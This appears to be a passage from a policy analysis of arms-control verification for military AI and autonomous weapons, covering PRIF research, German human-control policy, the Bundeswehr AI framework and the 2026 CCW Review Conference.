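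Rivals would also have to agree on whose program to use. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium leaves open whether states would accept findings from "opaque" algorithms. If an American program accused Russia of hiding a missile and nobody could explain why it flagged the picture, Russia would reject the finding, and neutral governments might reasonably do the same. The two countries could build a program together and test it on pictures chosen by both, but each would then have a copy it could practise deceiving. Keeping the program secret would protect against this but make its findings less credible.

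The usual answer is that AI should assist human officials, not replace them. In the satellite example, an analyst would use the program only to decide where to look, and the accusation would rest on a picture that both governments could examine, so it would matter much less how the program found it. This works for a missile launcher but less well when the evidence is a faint statistical pattern in trade or sensor data that no human can see unaided. Analysts who have just dismissed several hundred false alarms may also dismiss a real one, which is the opposite of the mistake made by an officer who approves every target.

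### What the CNTR Monitor adds

Verification was one of three main subjects in the *CNTR Monitor 2025*, along with military planning and the risk that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. According to PEASEC's summary, AI could help with verification by evaluating large amounts of data. Much the same hope appeared in Schörnig's book three years earlier.

The 2026 edition, *Verification in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, appeared in November. It focuses on verification technologies and also covers selected technology trends and their effects on global security. In its announcement, PRIF says that the many satellites now in orbit and their publicly available images have considerably changed what outsiders can know, while creating new vulnerabilities. AI can make data easier to select and analyse if its developers make it trustworthy. Quantum sensors use the behaviour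 of atoms or light to detect very small differences in, for example, gravity or magnetic fields. They could let inspectors take measurements that used to be difficult or much more expensive. Genetic methods could help trace engineered biological material to its origin.

According to the announcement, all of these need to be developed and tested under real inspection conditions. PRIF wants Germany to support new verification technologies in negotiations and to fund their move from basic research to practical use. Quantum sensing still seems to be largely at the stage of expert discussion. SIPRI (2026) held a roundtable on its use in nuclear verification only that November.

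Most of these advances make physical objects easier to detect. Better satellites will find more missile silos, and a better sensor may find a hidden chamber, but neither can show whether a human or a program chose a target. The new tools therefore strengthen the case for using AI to check arms control agreements much more than the case for agreements that limit military AI.

Information from civil society is a partial exception. In 2021 researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert near Yumen, without help from any government. Private investigators can also study drone wreckage and videos of attacks. A recovered processor, and sometimes the program on it, may show that a weapon was capable of choosing targets, which an inspector would not learn by watching it fly. Such evidence is patchy, and those who supply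 it may favour one side. Access can also end suddenly, as it did in March 2025, when the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's use of the commercial images it supplied through a US portal.

### Verification without a treaty

Few treaties with formal verification remain. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Russia stayed out of parts of its verification system from 2023, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. The new *CNTR Monitor* therefore examines verification "with and without treaties". CNTR's *Virtual Book Launch* (2026) explains that the world still needs reliable, internationally accessible shared knowledge about activities that could endanger peace.

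Even without an agreement, a government can make a promise on its own and let others check it. Patton and Podvig (2025) call this "demonstrative verification" in *Verification Without a Treaty*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that nuclear powers use satellites for much of the work inspectors do, under a treaty or an informal political arrangement. Satellites can count missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields. An informal arrangement might also attract China and other states that were never part of New START.

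Gubrud and Altmann's records could work in this way too, although they designed them for a treaty. A government that says its soldiers decide on every attack could start depositing hashes now and promise to open the files after a disputed strike. It alone would risk embarrassment, and it could stop whenever the embarrassment became too great. Still, its claim would be much more believable than one nobody can check.

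### The obstacle of political will

Better instruments may not matter if governments do not want limits. As an article in War on the Rocks puts it, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." New START is an example. Its limits applied to large objects that both sides knew how to count, and better sensors would not have brought Russia back into the inspections.

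The PRIF Blog article of November 2026 largely accepts this point, attributing the collapse of arms control mainly to politics. It adds that export controls are the only part of arms control in which states still show interest internationally, because they fear that new technology could reach their adversaries. Such controls mostly restrict other states' weapons. The article still calls for more attention to the peaceful uses of new technology. It draws on a workshop whose projects were at an early stage, so it is better evidence that research is under way than that the methods work. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium doubts that technology can make up for a lack of trust.

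The objection is right about governments that want an unrestricted advantage. It is weaker for those that would accept a limit if they could be sure their rivals were keeping it too. For them, the fear of being cheated is part of the political obstacle, and verification can reduce that fear. For example, both sides might want a rule that officers must wait before certain attacks, but neither could safely follow it alone.

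Verification methods also take a long time to build, so waiting for the politics to improve delays them further. An international group of seismologists began working on a network to detect nuclear tests in 1976, twenty years before states concluded a complete test ban. That treaty has still not entered into force, but its monitoring stations are running, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Seismologists can detect an explosion without the testing government's cooperation, but checking a decision made by software depends on someone having agreed to keep a record of it.

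## Advice to Germany and Europe, and what governments decided, 2014 to 2026

PRIF puts a good deal of effort into reaching officials because only governments can adopt the limits and records its researchers propose. Its best-known way of doing this is the Peace Report (*Friedensgutachten*), an annual assessment it publishes with other German institutes. In 2021 the partners were the conflict research centre BICC in Bonn, the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, and the Institute for Development and Peace. PRIF lists twelve authors for that year's chapter on armaments, including Schörnig and Ferl. The chapter was mainly about European control of arms exports.

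Two years later the same part of the report dealt with arms control in wartime, and Schörnig again contributed. Friedensgutachten's *Rüstungsdynamiken* (2023) called substantial disarmament unlikely for the time being. It recommended "soft" arms control, meaning crisis stability, crisis communication and secure command structures, to keep a misunderstanding from turning into a war. This fits Schörnig's worry about speed and avoids the problem of counting autonomous weapons, but it does not restrict the weapons themselves.

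When the German government was drafting its National Security Strategy, Meier, Brzoska and colleagues (2022), in *Für eine umfassende, globale und aktive Abrüstungs- und Rüstungskontrollpolitik*, asked it to state concretely how Germany would counter the looming arms races. They warned that deterrence carries too many risks unless arms control accompanies it. Ferl and Reinhold were among the ten authors.

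### Advice to the European Union

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of think tanks, gives researchers more direct access to policymakers. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) collects briefs first written for four seminars for the EU and its member states. Reinhold explained the technology of military AI and Hoffberger-Pippan the law. Alexander Blanchard, who explained the ethics, works at SIPRI, so not all of this advice is PRIF's.

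Hoffberger-Pippan started from Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. This duty clearly covers weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, but lawyers disagree about decision-support systems. Some want a review whenever such a system is an integral part of military decisions, while others think a state has to review these systems only if it has chosen to extend its reviews beyond weapons. On the second view, an army could skip legal review when it introduces software that proposes hundreds of targets.

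A weapon that keeps learning after deployment poses a different problem, because the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers approved. Some experts propose continuous monitoring or repeated reviews. Hoffberger-Pippan saw a case for banning such learning altogether, at least in weapons that identify and engage targets without further human input, since nobody can reliably predict how they will change. This is one of the paper's most practical ideas, because an army would lose little by accepting it. Engineers could still retrain the software on the ground, test it and load the new version before the next mission.

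Blanchard wrote about the ethical principles that NATO and several defence ministries have adopted. The available guidance for applying them is mostly questionnaires for engineers, buyers and operators, who may lack the expertise to answer. He wanted institutions with clear responsibilities and shared standards to take on more of this work.

The EU can do only a limited amount. Its AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Hoffberger-Pippan reported that the European Defence Fund requires meaningful human control to be possible in any project it supports on autonomous weapons that carry out strikes against humans. She also saw no convincing legal argument for exempting dual-use technology from the AI Act. Lawyers at the German defence ministry took a similar view in an opinion dated 30 January 2025, writing that an AI system is not exempt merely because the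 ministry or the armed forces use it. The two texts date from the same month, so their agreement does not show that either influenced the other.

### How PRIF graded German policy

Greenpeace Germany commissioned PRIF's fullest assessment of German policy. Baldus, Daase and eleven colleagues (2023) asked whether Germany deserves its reputation for constructive and ambitious arms control, and where it could do more. They covered ten years and seven fields, ranging from nuclear weapons to small arms and new technologies. They took a list of initiatives from the government's annual disarmament reports, compared it with other studies and some negotiating documents, then classified Germany's role in each field. The possible roles were initiator, supporter or follower for a state that promotes arms control, and opponent, hesitator or silent bystander for one that hinders it.

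Ferl and Reinhold judged Germany's record on autonomous weapons favorably, calling the country a "strong supporter" and at times an initiator. Germany chaired the informal talks in Geneva that produced a first substantial report in 2015 and an agreement in 2016 to set up a formal expert group. In 2017 Germany and France proposed a political declaration as a compromise between states that wanted a ban and those that rejected any regulation. Germany took fewer initiatives later, mainly because the talks had stalled, and Russia blocked all progress after its invasion of Ukraine. Germany still joined a statement by 70 states at the UN General Assembly in 2022 and introduced a resolution there with ten other states in 2023. Ferl and Reinhold criticized Germany for having no national strategy on autonomous weapons, unlike France, the United States and Britain.

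Germany's other grades were worse. It counted as a hesitator on military AI in general, where it had proposed no limits and was mostly interested in the technology's economic benefits. Schörnig gave his chapter on remotely piloted armed drones the subtitle "too little and too late". From 2014 the government was careful to keep these drones out of the debate on autonomous weapons, while the defence ministry wanted to buy some. The government pressed for transparency instead, and in 2015 it got armed drones included in the UN arms register. The Foreign Office did not begin to seek international principles for their use until 2020. Most observers thought this was too late, and even close allies showed little interest.

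The researchers concluded that arms control takes second place wherever Germany has security or economic interests of its own. Their method probably still makes the government look somewhat better than it should, because they took the initiatives from the government's own reports and used categories that measure how active a state is, not how strict a rule it wants. Every coalition agreement between 2013 and 2021 called for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, but a government that then proposes a non-binding declaration still counts as an initiator.

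### From human decision to "context-appropriate" control

In 2020 the German government told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, and that the decision to use lethal force and the responsibility for it must stay with humans. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert 2026), an article for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, compares this statement with the present position. In the Paris Declaration of February 2025, Germany made a political commitment to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a wording that lets the required human role vary with the situation.

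*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's (BMVg) framework for using AI, including in the armed forces (Bundeswehr), took effect on 9 April 2026. In it, the ministry distinguishes human control from human interaction. It writes that people should take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon requires this. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

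The ministry also lists conditions that Germany and France want all CCW parties to accept. The people in charge must have suitable training, understand how the weapon works and be able to judge its reliability. They must fix the purpose of the mission, the types of target, the duration and the area. They must test the weapon, review its legality, keep it within a responsible chain of command and answer for any violations of the law. An army that followed these conditions would rule out many reckless uses, but a commander could meet nearly all of them before launch and have no part in choosing the particular person or vehicle that the weapon attacks.

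Eckert thinks the ministry now interprets human control more broadly than before. This seems right, although the 2020 statement already left some room for a broad interpretation. It referred to the use of a weapon "as such", which could mean that a human switches on a ship's defences but does not approve each shot. Even so, a ministry spokeswoman told Correctiv that the decision to use military force remains with humans, but she would not say which steps of an attack a human must carry out.

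Germany also still supports a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons. The ministry and the Foreign Office define a lethal autonomous weapon system as one designed primarily to use lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive its surroundings, assess them, decide, act, evaluate the result and learn from it, without any human influence or control. This definition would exclude a drone that hunts tanks by itself, because it is not meant only for people, and a drone that hunts people with fixed software, because it does not learn. Both are autonomous weapons under the definition that Schörnig and Sauer teach, which requires only that the machine selects and attacks the target.

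The government's latest explanation to parliament, in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. Germany wants to ban the third group and regulate the second. Hardly any army wants a weapon it cannot control, so armies would lose little from the ban, and the main dispute is about how strict the regulation should be.

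### Two examples from the defence ministry

The ministry gave Correctiv two cases in which a weapon might act without further human interaction. In one, a ship's crew activates a defence system that then fights incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. In the other, a weapon directs suppressive fire at enemy positions so that others can rescue isolated soldiers. Suppressive fire keeps the enemy under cover and unable to shoot back, even if it hits no one.

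The German Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment for parliament, lists three conditions that many campaign groups and some states attach to meaningful human control. The operator must have adequate information about the aim, effects and context of an attack, a human must start the attack by a deliberate act, and the people responsible must be accountable for the consequences.

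Defence against missiles and drones approaching a ship passes this test fairly easily. The crew know the waters and have a radar picture, an officer activates the system, and the targets have nobody on board. There is also no time for anything else, because a missile flying at 280 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in little more than a minute.

Attack boats are different because they carry people, and a small fast boat may look like a fishing or smuggling boat on radar. At 40 knots, a boat takes about 16 minutes to cover the same 20 kilometres, which gives an officer time to look through a camera, call by radio or fire a warning shot. Meaningful human control would therefore require a separate decision for each boat, or at least each group of boats, unless so many attacked at once that the crew could not keep up. The ministry's example groups all three kinds of target together, although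 the argument from speed applies mainly to one of them.

It matters a great deal who chooses the positions for suppressive fire. If a soldier marks a machine-gun nest and the weapon fires at that spot for two minutes, it works much like ordinary artillery. The soldier knows the target and can check for civilians and for the people awaiting rescue. If the weapon instead looks for muzzle flashes or moving figures and shifts its fire to new places, it is choosing human targets, and nobody has checked whether the new place is a family's house or the figure is a soldier trying to surrender.

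Control would at least require a human to approve every new position, know where the isolated soldiers are, set a short time limit and be able to stop the firing. Jamming could prevent the human from stopping it, so the time limit would have to be short enough to be acceptable even then. The urgency of a rescue is a stronger reason to prepare these decisions in advance than to leave them to the machine, since a mistake could kill the soldiers being rescued.

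### The military case for autonomy

The 2020 assessment for parliament names speed and independence from a radio link as the main military advantages of autonomous weapons. Jamming in Ukraine has made the advantage of not needing a radio link much more concrete. The Bundeswehr says that AI can make up for a shortage of personnel, and that its soldiers may face opponents who let machines make decisions about attacks. The government told parliament that weapons with AI are necessary for defence, and that its risk management also considers the risks of *not* using AI.

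PRIF's researchers accept part of this. Reinhold told his European audience that AI lets weapons operate over longer distances and where communication is impossible. Schörnig and Sauer accept automatic missile defence such as Phalanx. They and the German government share the idea of limiting a weapon's targets, area and operating time, which would allow some autonomy when communications are jammed. They disagree when the targets are people, or when the area is so large that nobody knows who will be in it.

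They differ more on speed. Reinhold cites an American project that aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The Bundeswehr's AI concept includes deliberately overwhelming enemy commanders by rapidly combining AI with different weapons. This is a reasonable aim once a war has begun, but in a crisis it could add to the acceleration that Schörnig has warned of since 2018. That risk matters especially for Germany, which justifies these weapons largely as a deterrent, meant to work before any fighting starts.

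PRIF's advice is weakest on what Germany should do if Russia accepts no limits at all. The measures in the 2023 Peace Report, such as better crisis communication, could help even then, since neither side wants a war by mistake. But neither those measures nor a German refusal to automate would stop Russia from using any particular weapon, and refusing might put German soldiers at greater risk.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

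The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a Review Conference, which was to decide what should follow twelve years of talks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching them, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

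The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but states did not commit to binding rules or agree that the result would be a treaty. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, though ABC News reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Her optimism is partly justified, since the states now have a task and a date.

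Germany was not among the seven states that proposed negotiations. Eckert had reported in September that its diplomats were pressing in Geneva for more leeway for autonomous weapons, and had argued that permanent direct control by a human was unnecessary. This is consistent with the Franco-German conditions, which also rely on limits set in advance. Germany can thus favour international rules while weakening what they would require. The international lawyer Christian Marxsen took up both points on the second day of the conference. Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, wrote that the idea of human control still needs to be defined more precisely, and that Germany should work hard for international regulation.

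### Access and influence

PRIF has access to policymakers. European officials attended seminars based on its researchers' briefs, and the Foreign Office pays for much of CNTR. *Germany's Arms Control Policy Initiatives*, PRIF's English summary of the Greenpeace study, also notes that the government draws on the expertise of think tanks. But access has had limits. In the Greenpeace study, Schörnig complained that the government paid for workshops on armed drones without systematically including critics from peace research.

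It is much harder to find a decision that PRIF changed. The most promising candidate is the Bundeswehr's AI concept, which partly supplies the national strategy that Ferl and Reinhold found lacking in 2023. But they were not the first to ask for one, since their study cites a December 2022 article calling for a German directive on autonomy in weapons. The ministry traces the need for its new AI governance mainly to the EU's AI Act and NATO's AI strategy. For research on ethics and on other countries' use of military AI, it refers readers to the Bundeswehr university in Hamburg. It also says it aims to enable the responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it, wording that an arms control institute would be unlikely to choose.

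It is also hard to tell how much PRIF influenced Germany's position on human control. Rosert proposed human control as a legal principle in a PRIF paper in 2017, and Germany now uses a looser version of it in Geneva. But diplomats there had been discussing meaningful human control since 2014, and campaigners and other governments had also pressed for it.

Hoffberger-Pippan's proposal on learning weapons comes closest to matching the Bundeswehr's rules in substance. The Bundeswehr allows software updates even during a mission, but any retrained system must first pass validation again, under specialists who did not help develop it. A weapon that changed its own software in flight could not meet that rule. The ministry may well have arrived at the rule through ordinary engineering practice, since software testers routinely retest a program after changing it. The concept also requires tamper-proof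 archives of how AI systems are used. The Bundeswehr wants these for its own audits, but they could also hold much of what an outside inspector would need to check whether a human had made a decision.

PRIF has criticised the government despite depending on Foreign Office money, as in the Greenpeace study, which appeared in the first year of CNTR's funding. Funding can also have a subtler influence on which questions researchers choose. A ministry is probably more willing to fund new inspection technology than a study of whether its own idea of human control is too weak.

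Greenpeace, a campaign group with its own interests, wanted a more active German policy, and the researchers recommended one. But they also rated the government more favorably than a campaigner might have hoped, which is evidence of their independence. The two sides' roles should have been more clearly separated. The study lists only thirteen PRIF researchers as authors, while Ferl's publication list at the institute gives Greenpeace's disarmament campaigner, who wrote the foreword, as first author.

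Such commissions can also bring research to parliament. Thilo Marauhn, who leads PRIF's research group on international law, examined Germany's legal obligations on arms exports with Burck and Strobel in *Deutsche Rüstungsexporte*, a study that the children's aid organisation terre des hommes coordinated and edited. The study is now in the Bundestag's lobby register, where anyone can see which organisation used it to argue its case.
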